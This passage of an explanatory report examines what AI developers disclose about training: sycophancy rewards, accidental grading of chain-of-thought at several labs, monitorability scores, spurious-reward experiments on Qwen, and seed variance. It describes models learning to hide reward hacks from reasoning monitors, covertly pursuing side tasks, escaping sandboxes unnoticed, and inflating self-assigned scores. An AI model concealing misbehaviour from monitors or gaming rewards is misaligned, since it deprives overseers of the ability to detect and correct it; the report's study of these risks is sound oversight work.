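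OpenAI also changed the reward. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the new model's answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ones, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The card's account of these large improvements omits the weight of the new signal, how the grader detects flattery, and whether user ratings remained in the reward. If the same grader also produced the test scores, any flattery it misses would go undetected in both training and testing.

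OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its later disclosures about sycophancy are less detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the default models that ChatGPT received that August, describes training only in terms of data sources and filtering. Its table of contents lists no sycophancy test, though the card reports tests of emotional reliance. A May 2026 update apparently addressed sycophancy, which an announcement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* lists among the improvements. The official release note covers style, readability and the removal of a writing feature, and mentions no known limitations in the model's behaviour.

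In August 2024, OpenAI explained why it published such short notes. It wrote that it would like to describe exactly how a new version's answers differ, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. That is a fair reason for being vague about behaviour, but not for leaving out a new reward signal, which the developer chose and could name in one sentence.

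## Training runs that accidentally graded the model's written reasoning

OpenAI chose to reward user ratings when training GPT-4o, so it could have told a reviewer about the change. A developer can also change a reward without noticing. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally shown graders the model's chain of thought in some of their reinforcement learning. Developers try to avoid this because a model that loses reward for its reasoning may stop writing down whatever lowers its reward. A reviewer cannot tell from the finished model's reasoning whether this has happened.

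### How a grader can teach a model to keep quiet

A model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour that its final answer hides. OpenAI monitors chains of thought to detect reward hacking in its strongest models and in the agents it uses internally, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This works only as long as models keep writing out the reasoning that reveals misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warned that this monitorability may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

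An invented example shows how a grader can train a model to stop mentioning its cheating in its reasoning. The model has to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and sometimes cheats by deleting a failing test. In eight tries, it makes four honest attempts, which all fail, and cheats four times. Its reasoning mentions the deletion in two of the cheating attempts. Suppose first that the grader sees only the test results, and gives each cheating attempt 1 and each honest one 0. The average is 0.5, so every cheating attempt has an advantage of +0.5, whether or not the reasoning mentions the deletion. Training makes cheating more common, but the reasoning still mentions it about half the time.

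Now suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and gives 0 to any cheating the model admits. The average drops to 0.25. Silent cheating has an advantage of +0.75, while admitted cheating has −0.25, the same as an honest failure. Training now favours silent cheating over everything else the model tried. Someone who later counts the admissions will see them disappear, and may conclude that the model has stopped cheating.

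Developers can penalize a model's written reasoning without meaning to. A language model that grades answers for quality may give a lower score when the reasoning looks careless or dishonest, even if the grader's instructions never mention reasoning.

Google measured the effect of accidentally grading reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model did not mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking also became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent.

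Suppose those signs track the true number of hacks, and the run began with 100 hacks per thousand tasks. The model would have admitted 89 of them and not the other 11. By the end, there would be 126 hacks per thousand tasks, 80 admitted and 46 not. Hacking would have risen by 26%, but a monitor that counted admitted hacks would show a 10% fall, and one that counted hacking words would show a 61% fall.

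When Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. But the run with the penalty was a single small one, and the penalty specifically targeted hacking. A grader that sees the reasoning and mostly ignores it puts much less pressure on the model, and we can't tell from Google's run how much of that weaker pressure is harmful.

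### Anthropic's assurance and the errors behind it

In December 2025 Anthropic updated its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the chain of thought. The card for the next model, Opus 4.6, disclosed that a technical error had let the reasoning affect the reward in under 0.01% of training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. A disproportionate share of these episodes came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject related to misuse. Reviewers would particularly want to read the model's honest reasoning about such requests, so the error may have done more damage than the small percentage suggests.

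Anthropic also published a risk report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, in which it wrote without qualification that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but recommended deeper investigation of whether the model could obscure misaligned reasoning.

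Two months later, in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a far larger error. The code that calculates rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, a kind of reward model. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not give the share of episodes affected for those two models, although Redwood Research, an American AI safety non-profit, has applied the 8% figure to all three.

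The April update repeats the sentence from February but adds the word "generally", so it now says "We do not generally train models" in such ways. Anthropic's earlier assurance was probably sincere, because the error had gone unnoticed for a long time. But a reviewer who accepted it would have been wrong about Opus 4.6, and questioning the people who wrote it would not have helped, since they apparently didn't know about the error either. A review by METR had already led Anthropic to correct its account of how it trained the older Claude Opus 4.

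Anthropic does not know whether the larger error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it considers some effect plausible. Results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor, are suggestive. When allowed to reason at length, Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Anthropic suggested two possible causes in the Opus 4.6 card. The model had learned to reason by imitating earlier Claude models, and it sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers, which graders do score. But both were also true of Opus 4.5, so they don't obviously explain the difference. The grading error might explain some of it, as might any other change between the two models, and Anthropic's published evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

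Anthropic found evidence against one kind of damage, in which a model hides information in its choice of words or punctuation and uses it later in its reasoning. It trained two versions of the base model behind Opus 4.6 on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and the other with a paraphrase by another model. A paraphrase would have destroyed most of any hidden code, but the two versions scored about the same on a mathematics competition. The test doesn't detect omission, because a paraphrase can't remove a reason that the model never wrote down.

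The error did less harm to Anthropic's overall argument for safety than readers might expect from the 8% figure. Anthropic had written that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to find out whether it is attempting something harmful. Its argument relied on the weaker claim that a model can't do much step-by-step thinking about a subject without writing about it. OpenAI relies more on the reasoning itself, so a similar error could do more harm to its safety argument.

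### What OpenAI found and how it tested for damage

Shortly after Anthropic's disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such training. OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their bad intentions, and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard to protect the reasoning. Then, on 8 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading" that affected released models, in a post shared by Brockman (2026), one of its co-founders. Redwood had read the models' reasoning closely and had good contacts but still got the training history wrong, which shows how hard it is to judge this from outside.

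OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a grader can see the chain of thought, and ran it on past training. OpenAI gave a draft of its analysis to Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review discusses two affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

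To find out whether this had done harm, OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measured difference. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI then reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also described experiments in which different amounts of RL did not change various properties of a model's reasoning. In all but one of these experiments, the pressure on the reasoning covered more samples than in any of the released models.

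OpenAI calculates the monitorability score by having another AI model, the monitor, read the tested model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes 13 evaluations in 24 simulated settings. Some evaluations add a hint to the prompt in half of the attempts. If the hint changes the model's answers, the monitor should be able to tell from the reasoning. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. The basic version multiplies the two, so a monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones gets 0.72.

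Chance can distort such a score. Guan and colleagues describe an evaluation of sandbagging in which monitorability seemed to fall late in an RL run. By then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so many of the remaining apparent cases were ordinary wrong answers with no sandbagging for the monitor to flag. OpenAI's researchers now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a hint has a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this correction, the later part of the run has too few real cases to score. OpenAI also leaves out some kinds of result when there are fewer than three real cases. These rules are sensible, but they make the score poorly suited to measuring things a model does very rarely.

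OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking rates the model's monitorability slightly above that of GPT-5.2 Thinking and somewhat below that of GPT-5 Thinking. Monitorability fell substantially in two groups of evaluations, one on whether the model uses information from memory and another that includes a test for scheming. OpenAI read samples from both and concluded that much of the fall probably came from flaws in the evaluations, because the monitor and the grading program used different criteria. It will leave both tests out of future system cards until it fixes them. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and a comparison between different models could not have isolated the effect of the grading error. But the scheming test is one of the few that come close to what Redwood was worried about.

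OpenAI last updated that part of the card two weeks before it announced the error. The card's two paragraphs on training do not describe the graders.

### What the tests rule out and what they leave open

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. OpenAI's tests would probably have shown it if access to the reasoning had strongly affected the grader or had made the models' reasoning generally less informative.

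A rare but important change could have escaped both tests. Two graders that can't see the reasoning will sometimes disagree just because their instructions differ slightly. OpenAI found that a grader that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as those graders agreed with each other. Redwood guesses that this ordinary disagreement might be about 3%. If so, OpenAI could not have noticed if seeing the reasoning had changed a grader's score in 1% of episodes.

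Redwood imagines a model that mentions a misaligned wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes. The grader gives those episodes a lower score and scores the rest normally. The model learns not to mention the wish, and nothing else about its reasoning changes. The monitorability score stays the same because it measures other things.

OpenAI may know that this did not happen. Its staff, or models that search the transcripts for anomalies, might well have noticed such statements if they appeared in one episode out of a thousand. OpenAI told Redwood that it considered the scenario unlikely but could not share its reasons. Redwood agrees that it is unlikely, and estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the training taught these models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things.

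Even in that scenario, the chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful plan while the model was carrying it out, because the model would have learned only to stop mentioning its goals. But OpenAI would lose an early sign that the model had such goals. OpenAI might then use the model's outputs to train later models and pass the problem on.

### How much pressure is enough

Redwood tried to calculate an upper limit on the pressure the error could have exerted. It multiplied the length of the RL run by the share of episodes that the affected grader scored, then by the share of those in which the reasoning changed the score. OpenAI did not publish the length of the run, so Redwood supposed it might have been ten trillion tokens.

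| Share of affected episodes in which the reasoning changed the score | Share of the whole run | Tokens in a run of ten trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5% | 150 billion |
| 1% | 0.015%, or 1.5e-4 | 1.5 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.0015%, or 1.5e-5 | 150 million |

Redwood Research's review makes an arithmetic error for the hypothetical model that mentions its wish for power in 0.1% of affected episodes. The review multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gives 1.5e-4, but the correct product is 1.5e-5. A footnote uses 1% instead, because OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out an effect of that size, and correctly gets 1.5 billion tokens.

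Redwood also argues that even 1.5e-4 of OpenAI's RL might be more than almost any published research has used to study how quickly such training damages monitorability. The slip does not affect this argument if the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. If it changed only 0.1%, the pressure is ten times weaker than the review implies, and it is less clear that it exceeds what researchers have studied. Assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per episode (an invented figure), the 1% scenario corresponds to 150,000 episodes and the 0.1% scenario to 15,000. Even penalizing the same admission 15,000 times could be enough to damage monitorability.

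The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If access to the reasoning raises or lowers a grader's scores at random, the changes mostly cancel out and the model learns little from them. In Redwood's scenario, every change lowers the score for the same kind of statement. Redwood therefore asked for a more informative number, the average difference between scores given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the usual spread of rewards during training. The average would cover several versions of each grader's instructions.

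The calculation also assumes that many weak updates have the same effect as a few strong ones. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, Redwood expects *N* episodes to change the reasoning about as much as *N*/10,000 episodes in which it accounts for the whole spread. This follows from the simplest form of RL with a small learning rate. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but suspects that the teams training the largest models know much more. The limit therefore depends on both the optimiser and the amount of RL.

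Redwood called the amount of RL compute the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post. OpenAI's researchers know it but left it out because it is commercially sensitive. Every figure in the last column of the table is proportional to it. If the run was one trillion tokens long, each figure would be a tenth of the value shown.

OpenAI partly got around this by comparing the number of affected samples in its experiments with the number in its released models, which lets a reader judge the relative pressure without learning either number. Redwood found the comparison compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It doubted that the result carries over to rare admissions of misaligned goals, which RL might remove at a quite different rate, and suggested that OpenAI repeat the experiments on properties like these. Even if Redwood knew the compute,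 it would still need to know how quickly such admissions disappear under a given amount of pressure, which apparently nobody outside the companies has measured.

### Three ways to treat what a developer leaves out

How convincing OpenAI's analysis looks depends on what a reader assumes about the missing facts. Redwood found the post very reasonable if those facts are assumed to support OpenAI's conclusion, since the evidence fits a minimal effect on monitorability. But Redwood mostly disregarded claims made without evidence. The post looks a bit worse under that approach, because in several places OpenAI staff say that something is fine based on evidence they don't share.

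A reader could also assume that the developer reports selectively to persuade. Redwood considered the post "absolutely not convincing" by that standard. There is no sign that OpenAI reported selectively, and it disclosed the whole incident voluntarily. But a regulator that reviews many companies can't base its rules on the good faith of one, and would probably have to apply something closer to this standard.

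External review improved the disclosure. Redwood struggled to evaluate key claims in the draft because crucial information was missing. OpenAI then added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions, so it evidently could publish most of what Redwood needed once someone asked.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

The errors were fairly easy to find by checking the grader's input. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research suggests reading exactly what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If the chain of thought is visible in 8% of episodes, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5% of episodes, the sample would miss the problem 22% of the time, so 200 episodes would be safer. A sample of 100 would miss Anthropic's smaller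 error, which affected under 0.01% of episodes, at least 99% of the time. Because that error was concentrated near the end of training, Redwood proposes sampling more from influential stages.

Reading samples only works if the reader knows that the reasoning should not be there. Anthropic already screened its training tasks for reward hacks and incentives to seek power, and had fixed many faults that way, but those checks were not designed to catch misplaced reasoning.

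A developer can also run an automatic test on a much larger scale that alters the chain of thought in a finished episode, leaves everything else unchanged, and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader is using the reasoning. Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few person-hours, and built a fairly reliable process for catching such faults in a couple of person-weeks.

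These estimates come from outsiders, and Redwood describes its account of what went wrong at Anthropic as wild speculation. In that account, several groups built training tasks in parallel, any of which could expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. Redwood also concedes that the check is harder before a developer has trained a production model, because there may be no representative set of tasks to sample from. That difficulty would not excuse the fault in Mythos Preview, since two earlier models had the same one.

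Either test would be a practical way for an external reviewer to check the developer's assurances. A hundred grader inputs reveal far less than the model's weights or the full training data, and the developer could run the automatic test itself and show the reviewer the code and results.

OpenAI has since said that prevention "has to be built into the process". OpenAI (2026) listed four measures: better real-time detection of graders that can see the reasoning, stronger safeguards, stress tests of monitorability, and clearer internal guidance and checks.

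### Other ways to lose the same information

Redwood thinks activists and company staff shouldn't focus too much on keeping graders away from the chain of thought, because other parts of training may do more damage. Developers often fine-tune new models on the outputs of older ones. If an older model learned to leave things out of its reasoning, the new model can pick up the same habit even if no grader ever sees the new model's reasoning. Anthropic says Mythos Preview learned from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

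Grading only a model's answers can also affect its reasoning. A model that learns to sound tactful or confident in its answers may start to reason in the same style, particularly if it doesn't sharply separate the two. One Redwood Research researcher's informed guess is that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of this kind of spillover, and that the accidental grading was not the main cause. If this is right, confirming that no grader saw the reasoning would tell a reviewer only part of what matters.

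Pre-training also affects how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they control what their reasoning shows. Models were better at unwritten reasoning when their base model had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error based on the pre-training objective. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. RL and training on text written by other models could improve a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

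If they are right, ordinary progress in pre-training makes the chain of thought weaker evidence, even if no one makes a mistake. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks its models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. The post also cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes anything. Safety researchers had argued in September that Astra reasons less in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper on monitorability.

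*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

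The institute also tested monitors that see only a model's actions. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest of these, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of test episodes in which the model refused, and they come from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a reviewer who can no longer trust a model's reasoning and relies on its actions instead will miss more than before.

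Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of post-training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its eventual output. In three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models with undamaged reasoning. Because the method intentionally trains the chain of thought, a reviewer of a model trained this way would need to know what the training rewarded and would want to test monitorability with a measure not used in training.

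## Optimiser settings and random seeds: the Qwen experiments and repeated runs

A model's test scores can rise even when the rewards used in training don't depend on its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

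| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

A reviewer who saw only the first row would conclude that the developer had a good grader. But the same spurious rewards, which have little or nothing to do with correctness, often brought no improvement in Llama 3 or in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Shao and colleagues trace the difference to a pattern that Qwen learned in pre-training. It often works through a problem by writing computer code that it cannot run and then stating a result. It did this in 65% of its answers before training with spurious rewards and in over 90% afterwards. They argue that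 a setting in the optimiser strengthened the pattern.

### How clipping can turn random rewards into a steady push

The experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, like the method used to train Olmo 3, gives each answer an advantage relative to its group. If a coin toss decides the rewards, every answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Over many questions, the resulting updates should cancel out, and the model should drift without improving.

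They may not quite cancel because of clipping, the cap on how far an update can shift the model's probabilities. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers. For each token, let *r* be the probability the model gives it now, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer, and let *A* be the answer's advantage. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training tries to maximise the average of

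min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

where "clip" replaces any *r* outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token from a well-rewarded answer passes 1.2, making it more likely earns nothing further, so the updates stop pushing it up. If the same token came from a badly rewarded answer, the updates still push it down.

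| Current *r* | If the advantage is positive | If the advantage is negative | Average effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Pushed up | No push | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Pushed up | Pushed down | None |
| Above 1.2 | No push | Pushed down | Down |

Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token that started with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token that started at 0.1 passes the upper limit at just 0.12, and the updates then push it back down. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping favours whatever the model was already likely to write. For Qwen that includes reasoning in code, which apparently helps it with mathematics. If a model's habits don't help with mathematics, clipping still reinforces them but doesn't improve its results.

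None of this happens if the developer makes only one update per batch and the answers came from the current model, because *r* is then exactly 1 for every token. A reviewer who knows the value of ε therefore also needs to know the number of updates per batch.

Other researchers doubt that clipping is strong enough to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes a rival explanation based on the strength of the starting model. Its supporters hold that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a training signal, and point to gains in models outside the Qwen family.

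### Whether Qwen had already seen the test

Alibaba has not released the full data it trained Qwen2.5 on, so outsiders can't look up whether the model had seen the MATH-500 problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and letting it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

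The dates of the problems make the case stronger. Qwen completed six of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and none of the 30 from 2025, which were published after Qwen2.5 was released. If the model had known both years equally well, the chance of all six coming from 2024 would have been about 1%. It also completed none of the 100 problems in a new edition of LiveMathBench, another benchmark. An old benchmark hasn't necessarily leaked, though. Qwen completed only one of the 272 problems in Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

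Wu and colleagues think that spurious rewards help Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. To test this, they wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems the model could not have memorised, such as long expressions of fractions and powers. Rewarding correct answers to these problems steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers soon damaged the model's mathematics. The model's answers to MATH-500 problems also changed less during training than its answers to the random arithmetic, as one would expect if it was recalling memorised text.

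Wu and colleagues seem to go too far when they say these results rule out the explanation that Qwen is simply good at mathematics. Random arithmetic is free of leaks, but it is a different kind of task from a competition problem, and a habit that helps with one might not help with the other. The 2025 AIME is a better comparison because it resembles the tests that leaked. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains from random rewards largely vanished there too, although a test of 30 hard problems can't reveal a small gain.

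Much of what looked like learning was the model getting used to the layout of the questions. Qwen's base model does much worse when questions are in the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, training with random rewards brought the model roughly up to the score it could already get without the template. The version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions gained little. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a similar problem with the starting scores in several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Those scores didn't match official or standardised scores for the same models. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least improve a model's score more than putting a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

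These explanations can all be partly true. Clipping could explain how random rewards strengthened a habit, and reciting leaked problems may be one such habit. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A reviewer doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because under any of them a gain of 21 points on MATH-500 is poor evidence that Qwen had become better at reasoning.

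### Testing the explanations on models with open records

The dispute has lasted partly because nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's, since they don't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a list of sources, which is weaker evidence than a search of the text, and it doesn't address whether the test problems leaked.

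Researchers can search OLMo's training text and use its published checkpoints to vary one thing at a time. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. One changed more than the other, and the difference must come from the state of the model at the start. The same paper trained OLMo 2 on prompts made of random tokens, and the effect depended on whether the prompts included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. OLMo 2 can't have memorised random tokens, so a model can respond to random rewards without having seen the training problems before. This counts against memory as the whole explanation, although a model could still recall test problems during evaluation.

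*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found evidence that favours the memory explanation. It trained three models to give incorrect answers. Qwen3-8B, a newer Qwen model, improved substantially, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B still scored low. Neither of these two became noticeably better at completing truncated problems, so the training had not helped them recall problems from memory. But this comparison is weaker than one between two checkpoints of the same model, because the three models come from different developers and differ in far more than their exposure to the tests.

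To check their own work, Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards. They saw no gain, which they took as a sign that they had removed the test questions from the training data. A gain would have been a useful warning that some questions remained, but its absence is weaker evidence that they were removed, because Olmo may not share Qwen's habit of reasoning in code. Reviewers don't have to rely on this check alone, since anyone can search Olmo's training data for the test questions.

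Open records also help reviewers of closed models, because detectors of leaked data can be checked only on models whose training data is known. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested its detector on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models, whose technical reports list the practice problems from MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, as training data. The detector compares a model's results with a reference score and calculates how confident a reviewer can be that the problems had leaked. For OLMo 2, the version based on accuracy gave 87.9% confidence, while the best version gave over 99.8%. A reviewer who used the accuracy version and required 95% confidence would have cleared a model that had trained on the problems.

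### One recipe and many seeds

Luck affects ordinary training as well, because two runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. In one of their examples, models trained with different seeds to detect eye disease in photographs got similar scores on the standard test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The standard test scores did not indicate which model would do best with the new camera.

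Language models are more consistent across seeds, at least in pre-training. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, a family of small open models built for research, to give ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found that the models' test performance, internal representations and weight changes during training were largely stable across seeds, "with some exceptions". A reviewer usually has a single model and can't tell whether it is one of the exceptions. Even ten normal runs are weak evidence that exceptions are rare, because if a quarter of all runs went wrong, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten. The largest of these models has 410 million weights, and few developers can afford to repeat a run at the scale of a commercial model even once.

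Reinforcement learning can magnify differences between seeds, particularly when the reward is loosely specified. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on scores from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers, without any criteria. There were 60 runs, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the score. All began with the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, but each produced a different model. Before training, the model always said that it was Qwen, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, one version called itself the Guardian Angel of China, others claimed to have feelings, and one inflated its score by announcing that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and no developer would train a product this way, but it shows that a full description of the starting model, the prompts and the reward may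 not be enough to predict behaviour.

### What a single score is worth

Developers don't always say how many runs a score is based on. Suppose a developer reports that a new recipe scores 70 on a test, where an older recipe is known to average 67. Assume that the new recipe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the reviewer has no prior opinion about its average. These numbers are invented, but the spread is plausible, since the two seeds that Olmo's team tried on its mathematics data gave results 1.4 points apart.

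| What the 70 is | 95% range for the new recipe's average | Chance that the new recipe is better |
|---|---|---|
| The score of one run | 66.1 to 73.9 | 93% |
| The mean of ten runs | 68.8 to 71.2 | Over 99.99% |
| The best of ten runs | 64.4 to 69.0 | 50% |

The best of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Here that is 3.1 points, so a best score of 70 suggests a mean of about 66.9, which removes the apparent improvement. A reviewer who mistook the best of ten runs for a single run would be 93% confident of an improvement when the probability is really about 50%. Picking the best checkpoint within one run can inflate a score in the same way.

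A reviewer may care less about the recipe than about the one model that people will use, and the table can mislead on that. If the developer releases the best of its ten models, that model may really be better than the others, but how much better depends on what caused the spread in scores. Suppose that real differences between the models have a standard deviation of 1.6 points and test noise has one of 1.2, for a combined standard deviation of 2. Real differences then account for 64% of the variance, so about 2 points of the best model's 3.1-point lead over the mean are real and the rest is luck. On a fresh set of equally hard questions, it should score about 68.9. The mean of the ten scores is less useful here than for judging the recipe, because the released model could easily score 67 or 73. The reviewer should ask for all ten scores, which model the developer released, and how that model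 did on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Some traits may appear across many runs because the training procedure favours them. Of these, reward-seeking worries safety researchers most. A reward-seeking model habitually thinks about what will earn a high score and acts on it, as Anthropic's Haiku did after its developers planted that objective. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that spreading a fixed amount of compute over more varied tasks favours strategies that work across tasks, including reward-seeking.

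*Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler model, helps to show why. It assumes that every attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and that each approach gets better with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. Both the habit of reward-seeking and the skills can carry over to other tasks, and the amounts carried over add up. It also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeking attempt at the same task, which its author thinks is probably quite unrealistic.

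The model's main equation resembles a standard one from evolutionary biology. If *p* is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grows at a rate equal to the success rate of reward-seeking minus that of the ordinary approach. In an invented example, 1% of attempts involve reward-seeking and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If this difference of 0.1 stayed constant, reward-seeking would take 46 units of training to reach half of all attempts. But with a single task, the ordinary approach soon improves. If it catches up steadily over 20 units, the share of reward-seeking stops rising at about 2.7%, however long training continues.

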